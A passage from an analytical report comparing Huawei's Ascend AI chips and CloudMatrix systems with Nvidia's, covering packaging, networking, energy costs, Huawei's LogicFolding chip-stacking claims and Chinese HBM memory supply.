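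Epoch AI therefore describes Huawei's roadmap as mainly about packaging. Better design could provide part of the gain, since the 950 gets less performance from each transistor than Nvidia's chips do. But even if Huawei closed that gap entirely, it would still need about twice as much silicon in each package.

The 960PR would reach 8 PFLOPS a year before the 970, on the same N+3 process as the 950, so none of the gain would come from higher transistor density. Huawei may have added extra 4-bit circuits, as Nvidia did in the B300. If so, the chip's 8-bit rate would rise by less than fourfold.

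Larger packages are more likely to fail during assembly. The dies and memory stacks sit on an interposer, a thin base with dense wiring, and failing to attach any one of them can ruin the package along with all the good dies in it. The 910C joins two logic dies and eight memory stacks. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages of this generation work, which corresponds to a 97.8% success rate for each of the ten parts. At that rate, a package with seven logic dies and eight stacks would work 72% of the time.

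A larger package also makes each finished chip faster but adds little to total computing output. Suppose a wafer contains 43 good dies of 400 mm², as expected at the higher of the two defect densities used for the yield estimates. Huawei can turn them into 21 chips like the 950, totaling about 43 PFLOPS. Or it can put between six and seven in each package and get six chips like the 970, totaling about 52 PFLOPS. Each chip is four times as fast, but the wafer yields only 20% more computing, all of it from the denser process. Design improvements, by contrast, raise the output of every wafer.

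### CloudMatrix 384 against the NVL72

The other method is to connect more chips, and this is where Huawei comes closest to Nvidia. Engineers call a group of chips that share the fastest available network a scale-up domain. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in one rack with copper cables. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, with optical links between the racks. Huawei had deployed more than 300 of the systems underlying CloudMatrix 384 by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

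The comparison below uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the version on sale when CloudMatrix appeared. The power figures and the NVL72's computing rate and memory are estimates SemiAnalysis published in April 2025.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Computing rate, 16-bit | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Memory | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
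| Link speed per chip, each way | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.44 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Energy per 16-bit operation | 1.9 picojoules | 0.8 picojoules | 2.3 |

Huawei's system is stronger in computing rate and memory, so a large cluster can make up for weak chips. However, it uses more than five times as many chips and 2.3 times as much energy per operation.

The advantage in computing speed also depends on how many bits each number uses. The 910C has no circuits for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, while an NVL72 with B300s can do about 970 PFLOPS at 4 bits. For a model that runs well at 4 bits, Nvidia's single rack is more than three times as fast as Huawei's sixteen racks combined.

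### Losses in the network and in software

Chips in a cluster have to exchange results, and weaker chips spend a larger share of their time on this. If they do not calculate and communicate at the same moment, the time for a job is roughly

time = work / (*N* × *p*) + data / *b*

where *N* is the number of chips, *p* the computing rate of each, *data* the amount that each chip must exchange and *b* the speed of its link. In one of the most common exchanges, every chip holds a partial result and the group has to add them up. Each chip then sends almost twice the size of the result, however many chips take part. Adding chips shortens the first term but leaves the second as it was.

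Suppose an NVL72 spends 80% of its time on calculation and 20% on such exchanges. On a CloudMatrix, which computes 1.67 times as fast, the calculation would take 48% of the NVL72's total time. The exchanges would take 45%, because each link is less than half as fast. The whole job would take 93% as long, so the CloudMatrix would be only about 8% faster overall despite its 67% lead in computing rate. Good software reduces this loss by running calculation and exchanges at the same time.

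Huawei's CloudMatrix compares better with Nvidia's NVL72 on jobs too big for one Nvidia rack. Traffic between NVL72 racks runs at only 0.1 TB/s per chip, a quarter of the rate CloudMatrix maintains among all 384 of its chips.

Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD will be much larger, connecting up to 8,192 950DTs in 160 cabinets, with a total of 16,000 PFLOPS at 4 bits. At this size, Huawei can no longer connect every chip to every other at full speed. The design groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system. Distant chips have to communicate through several shared connections. The advertised link speed, about 1 TB/s each way, is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Epoch AI points out that Huawei has not published figures showing how much of that speed is available across the whole system.

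Such a network suits the many large language models that are divided into smaller parts called "experts", only a few of which process any given piece of text. An operator can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip stores and runs fewer of them. The messages between chips are tiny, so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the bandwidth of its links.

For the 960 generation, Huawei is moving to near-packaged optics, which shorten the copper path by converting electrical signals into light beside the chip package. Li (2026), in *Huawei Connect 2026*, reports that Huawei designed the system for models with up to 10 trillion parameters. One version, the 960E, has just over 4,000 chips, about half as many as the Atlas 950, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Huawei’s newer systems can support models containing 10 trillion parameters*.

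Software can reduce performance more than the network does. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia hardware generated 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) a second per GPU with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software platform, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

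The software disadvantage could shrink faster than the hardware one. Xu promised to open-source most of CANN's code by the end of 2025, and Chinese labs that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and fix its faults. Better software also improves the performance of chips that Huawei has already sold.

### When cheap electricity makes up for inefficiency

A CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation as an NVL72, so to match the NVL72's electricity bill for the same work, its owner would have to pay, for example, 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8. But electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. For each 16-bit PFLOPS, the CloudMatrix draws about 1.06 kW more than the NVL72, or about 9,300 kWh over a year of continuous use, which costs $560 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 by Epoch AI's estimate, or about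 $18,000 per 16-bit PFLOPS. The extra electricity would cost about $2,800 per PFLOPS over five years, so a Huawei system would break even without any discount on electricity if it cost 16% less per PFLOPS than the B300.

Huawei's main difficulty is that its chips cost more for the same computing power. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 per 8-bit PFLOPS, compared with about $9,000 for Nvidia's B300. Five years of electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would add only about $1,200 to the B300's figure, so the 950DT would be more expensive even if its power were free. At 4 bits, the 950DT costs 3.4 times as much per PFLOPS as the B300. The gap may have widened since, because Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

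Nvidia's best chips are not directly available to most Chinese buyers, though, so their concern is whether they can power the chips they can get. A thousand CloudMatrix systems draw about 560 MW, compared with about 240 MW for Nvidia racks with the same 16-bit computing rate. China has been adding hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year, so an extra 320 MW is a minor burden.

Energy efficiency would become important if China had plenty of chips. A data centre limited to 1 GW could run about 540,000 PFLOPS of CloudMatrix systems or 1.24 million PFLOPS of NVL72s. A fleet a hundred times as large as Huawei's thousand systems would need 56 GW, about 32 GW more than Nvidia systems with the same total performance, and power stations and transmission lines on that scale take years to build. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, the generation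 that includes the B300. If that is correct, the energy gap will grow unless Huawei improves just as quickly.

### Nvidia can build larger systems too

Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley quoted by The Straits Times, argues that "the effective gap is narrowing" through packages with several dies, advanced packaging, optical networking and joint design of hardware and software. Nvidia also uses all of these methods. TSMC plans to increase its largest packages from 5.5 times the area of a single exposure in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Nvidia plans to expand its scale-up domain from 72 GPUs to 576 in 2028, and later perhaps to 1,152.

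Huawei leads in system size by using many more processors, as Xu's own figures show. He said that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's first Rubin system and 6.7 times its computing power. Nvidia at the time counted each of the two dies in a package as a GPU, so the Rubin system's 144 GPUs are 72 packages. Huawei would therefore use 114 times as many packages for 6.7 times the computing power, which on paper gives each Ascend package about one-seventeenth the computing power of a Rubin package.

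Nvidia has had little reason to build a SuperPoD of its own, because its stronger chips let it keep most of the heavy traffic inside one rack. A SuperPoD would need more switches and optical parts, which use power and can fail, and programmers would have to allow for each chip's position in the network. If customers came to need larger domains, Nvidia could adopt a layered network like Huawei's, but Huawei cannot use TSMC's 3 nm process.

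The gap between individual chips will depend on which of Huawei's plans come true. Epoch AI projected that it would grow to 17.5-fold in 2027, with Nvidia's Rubin at 35 PFLOPS at 4 bits and Huawei's 950 at 2. It expected Huawei to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024 only with the 970, four years later. If the 960PR arrives on time with 8 PFLOPS, the gap to Rubin will be only 4.4-fold, and Huawei will trail the B200 by a little under three years. But Epoch AI expects the Rubin Ultra, now due in 2028, to be one to two times as fast as Rubin, which would make it 4.4 to 8.8 times as fast as the 960PR. Huawei would then be about as far behind as it was in 2026, despite having quadrupled its 4-bit rate.

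### Enough for its own tasks

A chipmaker that is behind may not need to match the leader. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new staff in September 2026 that the goal was for Ascend chips to run every AI model, in China and beyond. That is a more modest aim than outperforming Nvidia, and it depends more on memory bandwidth than on peak arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the 4-bit arithmetic performance of Huawei's 950DT, but only twice the bandwidth. At $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's planned 960DT would have 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, more than the B300's 8 TB/s, though Nvidia's Rubin will have 22 TB/s.

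DeepSeek's plans fit this division of labour. It intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. On paper, that is about as much computing as 80,000 H100s. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still train their models largely on Nvidia hardware. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) cites Xu for the claim that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. This shows that many customers can use Ascend chips, but it is weak evidence of which chips they would prefer, because export controls keep Nvidia's best products out.

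Weaker chips can be good enough for a company that runs an existing model for a known number of users. The company needs a fixed amount of computing, which chips several years behind can supply at a higher cost. A lab trying to train the world's best model needs about as much computing as its rivals have, so its requirement rises with every new Nvidia generation.

Huawei cannot yet make enough chips even for the easier task. Shilov reported that it has shelved its plans to sell them worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds its supply. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, noted that the company admitted the shortage at the same event where it moved its launch dates forward.

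## Huawei's plan to stack logic vertically

Huawei can widen its packages for a few more generations, but each layer of silicon will still hold only as many transistors as SMIC can print. Its longer-term plan is to stack one layer of logic on another. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, presented the plan in Shanghai in May 2026. It combines the Tau scaling law, a theory of what chip designers should try to improve, with LogicFolding, a way of building stacked chips. She said that Huawei's best chips would match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, without EUV. SMIC's shares rose 7.6% after the announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei claims sanctions-busting breakthrough with 1.4nm-class chips by 2031* (2026).

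### What tau measures

In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, He Tingbo (2026) argues that the benefit of smaller transistors to users was saved time, because the transistors switched faster and signals travelled shorter distances. She proposes that designers measure time directly, as a delay called tau (τ), and reduce it at every level, from a single transistor that switches in about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second) to a data centre that responds in about a second.

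The name "τ scaling" comes from the formula τ = RC, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era*. R is a wire's resistance and C is its capacitance, and their product determines how long a signal takes to travel through it. Both grow with the wire's length, so the delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length. Making a wire 30% shorter cuts its delay roughly in half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Designers can speed up long wires with buffers, small amplifiers that refresh the signal, but these take up space and use power. Shorter wires also save energy because they have less capacitance to charge.

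This much is ordinary electrical engineering, but the "law" is looser. Each generation is supposed to divide tau by a factor α, which the paper puts at about 1.3 a year for phones, 1.5 for self-driving systems and up to 10 for AI systems. Dennard derived his gains from the physics of shrinking a transistor, whereas the values of α come from Huawei's own products and differ between markets, so they are closer to targets than to predictions. Tau also leaves out price. Transistors became cheaper as well as faster under Moore's law, but a second layer of silicon costs roughly as much as the first.

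### Splitting a circuit between two dies

A digital circuit works in steps timed by a clock. Between one tick and the next, signals have to pass from one set of storage cells through a series of gates to another set. The slowest of these routes, the critical path, limits the clock speed. LogicFolding shortens it as follows:

1. Designers divide the circuit between two layers, so that gates far apart on a flat chip can sit above one another.
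2. The foundry makes each layer on its own wafer, complete with wiring.
3. It polishes the two wafers, turns one over and aligns them face to face, with an error below half a micrometre (µm, a thousandth of a millimetre).
4. It fuses the copper pads on one wafer directly to those on the other, without solder. This is hybrid bonding.
5. Vertical channels through the silicon of one layer, called through-silicon vias, connect the stack to the outside.

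He Tingbo reports that folding removed about 30% of the wire length in one processor core and more than half of the buffers that distribute its clock signal.

The bonds need to be close together, or signals lose time travelling sideways to reach one. Huawei's first product has a bond every 1.5 µm, which leaves room for about 53 million on a 120 mm² die. 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026) reported a consistent figure of over 50 million, which Huawei published in November. Only about a tenth of the bonds carry signals, and most of the others supply power. At N+3's density, about 250 transistors lie under each bond and over 2,000 under each signal bond. Huawei therefore cannot yet move single gates freely between layers, and it folded only selected critical paths.

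Huawei's bonding pitch has room to shrink. Its test chips for 2027 already have a 1 µm pitch, and the company plans to reach 0.72 µm within three years. Researchers at imec demonstrated face-to-face bonding at 0.25 µm in 2025, according to VLSI Symposium's *2025 年度 VLSI 技术与电路研讨会的技术亮点* (2025).

Companies stacked dies long before Huawei did. AMD's V-Cache, for example, adds a die of cache memory above or below a processor. Each die holds complete blocks, which exchange data through the bond. Ahmad and Wagner explain that LogicFolding goes further by splitting a single logic block across dies, so a signal may have to cross the bond in the middle of a calculation. This requires more from the bond and the design software, but it can speed up the logic itself, while a cache die mainly adds memory.

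### What is inside the Kirin 9050 Pro

The first LogicFolding chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared in September 2026 in Huawei's most expensive phones. On September 30, the analysis firm Kurnal Insights published photographs of its two dies. One carries the computing logic and the other mostly memory, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits. Bùi, reporting on a teardown by the reviewer Geekerwan, compares the design to V-Cache.

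The first product looks much more like the older technique than Huawei's presentation suggested. He Tingbo's definition of LogicFolding still includes it, because the definition covers memory and analog circuits as well as logic, and she had described the first version as deliberately conservative. The photographs show which blocks are on which die, but they may not show whether Huawei moved a few gates of a critical path to the other layer. The phone is good evidence that Huawei can bond two dies closely and sell the result, but much weaker evidence that it can split a large arithmetic unit between them.

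Most of the performance figures come from Huawei:

| | Kirin 9050 Pro | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density per footprint | 238 MTr/mm², up from 155 | Huawei's calculation |
| Top clock speed | 3.1 GHz, up from 2.75 GHz | Huawei |
| Power at equal performance | AI unit down 66%, graphics down 58%, fast CPU core down 41% | Huawei's measurements |
| Peak performance | AI unit up 140%, graphics up 40% | Huawei |
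| Die size | two dies of 120.65 mm² | Kurnal Insights, from photographs |
| Processes | N+3 for logic, N+2 for memory | an online analyst's reading of the photographs |

Huawei also reported a 42% gain in overall performance. According to TrendForce, that figure compares the new phone with one that used the Kirin 9020, so it includes the gains of the Kirin 9030 in between. Bernstein analysts estimated that the new chip cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to about three.

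### Where the power savings come from

Critics had expected a stacked chip to overheat because two layers give off heat through the area of one. He Tingbo (2026) replied in September, in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, with the power measurements in the table. She argued that moving data uses most of a chip's energy and that folding shortens the distance the data travels.

Nearly all of the 41% power saving that Huawei claims for its new CPU core comes from running it at a lower voltage and clock speed. According to Epoch AI, Huawei compared the new core at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts with the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. Switching power is proportional to capacitance, clock speed and the square of the voltage, so those settings alone multiply the power by (0.9 / 1.1)² × (2.5 / 2.75), or 0.61, a saving of 39%. Shorter wires may still account for some of the saving, because a core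 with shorter critical paths can meet its timing at a lower voltage. Huawei measured the 13% higher clock speed at the full 1.1 volts, so the core can't deliver the power saving and the extra speed at the same time.

The results for the AI unit are similar. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) reports that the unit performed the same 29 trillion operations a second at a 63% lower clock speed, with its voltage cut from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. The lower voltage reduces the energy per operation by 58%. If moving data takes 80% of the energy and the wires are 20% shorter, as Huawei says, the shorter wires save 16% of the remaining energy. Together they cut power by 65%, close to the claimed 66%.

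Huawei's figures are thus plausible, but most of the saving comes from running the unit slowly. To do the same work at a 63% lower clock speed, the unit has to do 2.7 times as much per tick, which takes many more arithmetic circuits. Any designer with spare silicon area can do this on a flat chip. Stacking let Huawei do it without enlarging the chip's footprint, which matters in a phone. TrendForce reports that He Tingbo acknowledges the trade-off. She notes that her law is about saving time, so a chip can draw more power if its designers use all the time saved to run the clock faster.

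### What "1.4 nm-equivalent" means

Huawei expects its chips' transistor density to reach 400 MTr/mm² in 2031. That figure is higher than a foundry would quote for the same chip, for two reasons.

One is the formula. Huawei calculates density as

2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

For N+3, Huawei's formula gives 2 / (57 nm × 228 nm), or 154 MTr/mm², close to the company's figure of 155 for the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner measured the same dimensions but calculated a density of 113.4. The 2 in the formula is the pair of transistors at each gate position, so Huawei assumes that cells use every position, but real cells need gaps between them. A simple gate with two inputs has four transistors and is three gate pitches wide, which gives 1.33 transistors per pitch. The standard weighting of simple and complex cells gives about 1.47 per pitch. Wu Zihao, a consultant quoted in Caixin's *Huawei's Bid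 to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026), calculated that Huawei's formula inflates density by 35.7%. Dividing 400 by 1.357 gives 295, the figure Ahmad and Wagner use for 2031.

The other reason is that Huawei counts the transistors in all layers but the area of only one. The table converts between the formulas and gives every density per unit of footprint. The A14 figure is the density of TSMC's 2 nm process plus the gain TSMC has promised.

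| | Year | Logic layers | Huawei's formula (MTr/mm²) | Standard formula (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | 2025 | 1 | 155 | 114 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | 2 | 238 | 175 |
| Huawei's plan | 2030 | 2 or more | 292 | 215 |
| Huawei's plan | 2031 | 2 or more | 400 | 295 |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 (planned) | 1 | about 420 | about 310 |
| AMD MI450X | 2026 | 2 | about 625 | 460 |

By the same formula, Huawei's 2031 density target is close to that of A14, TSMC's 1.4 nm class process. The claim of equivalence is therefore roughly fair for transistors per unit of package area. But TSMC plans to reach that density in a single layer three years earlier, and its customers can stack layers too. AMD's MI450X, an AI chip, puts a 2 nm die on top of a 3 nm one. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that, by Huawei's method, it has 1.56 times the density in 2026 that Huawei hopes to reach in 2031. Their figure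 adds the achievable densities of the two processes and assumes that logic fills both dies. AMD has used its base dies for cache and communication circuits, so the real number of transistors is probably lower, but the Kirin's lower die has the same limitation.

The number of transistors per footprint also doesn't measure how good each transistor is. Two stacked 7 nm class layers still consist of 7 nm class transistors. Zhang Binlei of the consultancy ZICC told Caixin that folding was an engineering breakthrough, but warned that architecture cannot erase the performance gaps between manufacturing generations.

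It is unclear how Huawei will reach 400 MTr/mm². Its roadmap rises by only about 5% a year from 2026 to 2030, then jumps by 37% in 2031. Two full layers of N+3 would reach only about 310 on Huawei's formula. Ahmad and Wagner suggest that Huawei could add a third layer, make some use of EUV or use much denser DUV patterning. Two full layers of their projected N+5 would be enough, at 327 MTr/mm² on the standard formula, but SMIC would first have to master backside power.

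### Two wafers for one chip

Stacking raises a chip's transistor density per unit of footprint without getting more transistors out of a wafer. By Huawei's figures, the Kirin 9050 Pro has 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, but they are spread over two layers of silicon. Each square millimetre of silicon therefore holds 119 million, compared with 155 million in the Kirin 9030. The two dies total 241 mm², about 70% more silicon than the Kirin 9030's single die.

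Yield losses can raise the cost further. Huawei bonds whole wafers together, so it cannot pick out the good dies first, and if either die in a pair is bad, it loses both. At the defect density implied by a 70% yield for the Kirin 9020, about 73% of 120.65 mm² dies would work, but only about 53% of pairs would, before counting any bonding failures.

He Tingbo told the conference that the new chip's yield was already slightly better than its predecessor's, Caixin reported. Her paper gives a yield of about 100% for the bonding process, which includes spare connections to replace faulty ones. A higher chip yield is possible even if the simple calculation is right about defects, because one of the two dies is mostly memory, which manufacturers can repair by switching in spare cells. An analyst quoted by IT之家 was more doubtful, noting that Huawei had put the chip only in its top models.

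Stacking reduces yield far more for large AI dies. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 30% of 400 mm² dies work, or 43 per wafer. Two wafers can therefore supply 43 chips that each have two dies side by side. If Huawei bonded the wafers together instead, only 9% of the pairs would have two good dies, leaving 13 chips. Switching off faulty arithmetic units would raise both numbers, but the stacked version would still lose more chips to defects.

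Huawei could avoid most of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding them one at a time. But wafer bonding makes a fine pitch easier to achieve because it aligns everything at once, and the tools for it may be easier to buy. B. W. Yang, a professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University quoted in TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, says that tools for bonding single dies face strict export controls, while wafer bonders, a speciality of Austria's EV Group, remain more accessible. Epoch AI, however, lists neither type as controlled. Even if Huawei bonded only good dies, stacking would only match the 43 chips that it can already get by placing dies side by side. Stacking can improve each chip, but it does little for a producer whose main problem is total computing output.

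### From phones to AI chips

Huawei's best argument for stacking in AI chips is that it could speed up access to memory. In a conventional package, memory sits beside the logic die, and all data has to enter through the die's edges. Doubling the die's length and width gives it four times the area for computing but only twice the edge for data. Adding a second layer of logic makes this worse, because it adds computing without adding any edge. He Tingbo therefore plans to bond memory to the face of the logic as well, so that the number of connections grows with the area. Slow memory often limits AI chips, so this could matter more than the density figures that made headlines.

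Heat is a greater obstacle to stacking in an Ascend chip than in a phone chip. Epoch AI notes that a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend chip draws hundreds. Two 400 mm² dies drawing 200 watts each would give off 50 watts per square centimetre if they sat side by side. Stacking them would double that to 100, and the heat from one die would have to pass through the other. Huawei could again run more arithmetic units at a lower voltage and clock speed, but it would then need far more of SMIC's wafers for the same output.

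Adding a third layer is harder than adding a second, because two layers can meet face to face but a third has to connect through the silicon of the middle one. The vias that make this connection take space away from logic, and each one adds resistance and capacitance. According to He Tingbo's paper, folding is worthwhile only where the time saved on wires exceeds the time lost in the vertical links. Export controls also matter more for a third layer. Epoch AI says they don't cover most tools for bonding two layers but do cover the tools that fill vias with metal.

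The paper calls better design software "the single most important enabling investment for the next decade". Existing programs arrange circuits on a flat surface, but a program for folding has to place cells in both layers at once. It also has to check the timing of paths that cross between the layers, even though the two wafers may come from different batches with slightly different transistors. Huawei has early internal tools, and researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype.

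These problems explain why Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small, run cool and are made in large numbers, so it can practise on them. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding, the 990, is not due until around 2030. The Ascend chips planned before then, up to the 980, will not use it.

### Nvidia plans to stack logic first

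Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's A16 process. Epoch AI estimates that Feynman will have more than 500 MTr/mm² of footprint if both layers are A16 logic. Huawei's 2028 chip, the 970, will have a single layer with about 137 MTr/mm², so the density gap would widen from roughly twofold to nearly fourfold. If the folded Ascend of 2030 reached the 215 MTr/mm² that Huawei's phone roadmap implies for that year, Feynman would still be at least 2.3 times as dense, and Nvidia could by then be selling Feynman's successor.

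Nvidia's Jensen Huang called Huawei's approach solid but said it posed no threat to TSMC, which had worked on stacking for a decade, according to Caixin. Huang has an interest in saying so, but TSMC did present its own hybrid bonding technology in 2018 and had it in mass production by 2022. Hutcheson (2026) was blunter in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, finding "little new here".

Huawei responds that others have stacked complete blocks, while it redesigns the circuit itself around the vertical connections. According to Downing, Bloomberg reported in October that Qualcomm, the American phone chip designer, would license patents behind LogicFolding. The deal gives Huawei's claim some support, but companies also buy licences to avoid lawsuits, so it does not show that Qualcomm plans to use the method. If Qualcomm does use it, it can apply it to the denser transistors it buys from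 TSMC.

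## Memory supply and total computing output

Stacking may give Huawei better chips in the 2030s, but the fourth premise is about quantity. Total computing output is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each, so a producer that trails in both is much further behind in total output than in either one.

By Epoch AI's central estimate, Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips, 3.9 times as many. The average Nvidia chip is also about 6.6 times as powerful. Nvidia's total output is therefore equivalent to 23 million H100s, 26 times Huawei's 880,000. Nvidia's newest chips have only about twice the transistor density of SMIC's. Larger dies, better design and higher volume account for the rest of the gap.

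Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei is about four years behind in both chip performance and total computing output. A 25-fold gap in output fits a four-year lag if Nvidia's output grows about 2.2-fold a year, which is close to the growth Epoch AI expects up to 2028. Huawei has to grow that fast to keep the gap from widening. It nearly doubled its chip production from 800,000 in 2025, but its computing output grew more slowly because the new Ascend 950 has a lower H100-equivalent rating than the 910C.

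The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reached a similar result using assumptions it called very aggressive. If Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its computing output would still fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's.

### The memory behind 1.5 million Ascends

Epoch AI based its estimate on memory supply, assuming that Huawei can get enough logic dies to match. It worked out which Ascend chip could use each kind of memory and how many of those chips the supply could equip. The last column shows the number of chips multiplied by each chip's H100-equivalent rating.

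| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Rating | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

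Chips with foreign HBM make up a third of the units but 43% of the computing output. Those with Chinese HBM contribute only 14%.

The figure for the 910C depends heavily on how much of the HBM stockpile Huawei received. Chinese buyers had collected about 13 million 16 GB stacks before the American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of them, or about 166 million GB. Its production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million GB, including the memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million GB or so would be enough for 280,000 of the 910C chips. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks instead, the remainder would be enough for only about 150,000.

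Smuggled memory is even harder to count. Epoch AI estimated the quantity from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and called the result highly speculative. It estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile unused to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026.

The figure of 750,000 units for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, though that is also the company's own projection. These doubts don't change the main result, because even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

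H100-equivalents don't account for memory, networking, software or the type of workload. Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. By their specifications, the 1.5 million Ascends would have a combined bandwidth of about 3.9 million TB/s, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total on Epoch AI's figures. Accounting for Huawei's weaker software would make the comparison less favorable.

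The specifications may also overstate the performance of the chips Huawei ships. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many variants of the 950 with different numbers of cores, memory stacks and cache sizes. They explain that only a fraction of the dies and stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker logic. Some variants may exist only for testing, and Huawei has not published how many of each it sells. If weaker versions are common, the figure of 880,000 is too high.

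### Why HBM is scarcer than logic

AI chips use nearly all the world's HBM but only a small part of its advanced logic. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took over 90% of HBM by value and about 12% of the logic dies made at 3 to 5 nm. If advanced logic runs short, a government can move wafers from phone chips to AI chips. No other large group of users has HBM to divert, so relieving an HBM shortage requires more production.

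HBM is made from ordinary computer memory, called DRAM. The manufacturer etches vertical channels through the DRAM dies, fills the channels with metal, thins the dies and stacks eight or more of them. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could process more than 250,000 DRAM wafers a month in September 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, but it had not yet installed the equipment to convert much of that capacity to HBM.

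Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei's share of that supply falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, because designers such as Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu also want it. XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and all of it goes to Huawei.

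Epoch AI assumes that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip, so Ascend chips finished in 2026 use memory that CXMT began making between about August 2025 and July 2026. CXMT's capacity during that period was well below the year-end figure of 30,000 wafers a month. Because of this lag and the gradual increase in capacity, the 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM is a quarter of what 30,000 wafers a month all year would produce. If CXMT expanded early in the year or worked faster than Epoch AI assumes, the table's figure of 240,000 chips could be far too low.

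Export controls slow CXMT but don't stop it. Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and could still buy leading equipment for the vertical channels from Japan. The newest machines for bonding the layers are restricted, but older ones can do the job more slowly at little extra cost. The company can also send the stacking work to Chinese packaging companies.

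China's negotiating position suggests that it sees the same bottleneck. Patel and colleagues reported that in the 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax its limits on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### Half of the new chips do without HBM

Huawei designed the 950PR around the memory it could get. At the start of 2026, CXMT made too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips, but it made plenty of LPDDR, the cheaper low-power memory common in phones. The 950PR therefore has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

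Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph that the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR than to HBM, because the modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM's short, dense wiring. But Shan and Patel, who tested a 950PR, describe its memory as HBM, and Epoch AI says CXMT may have made a hybrid for Huawei.

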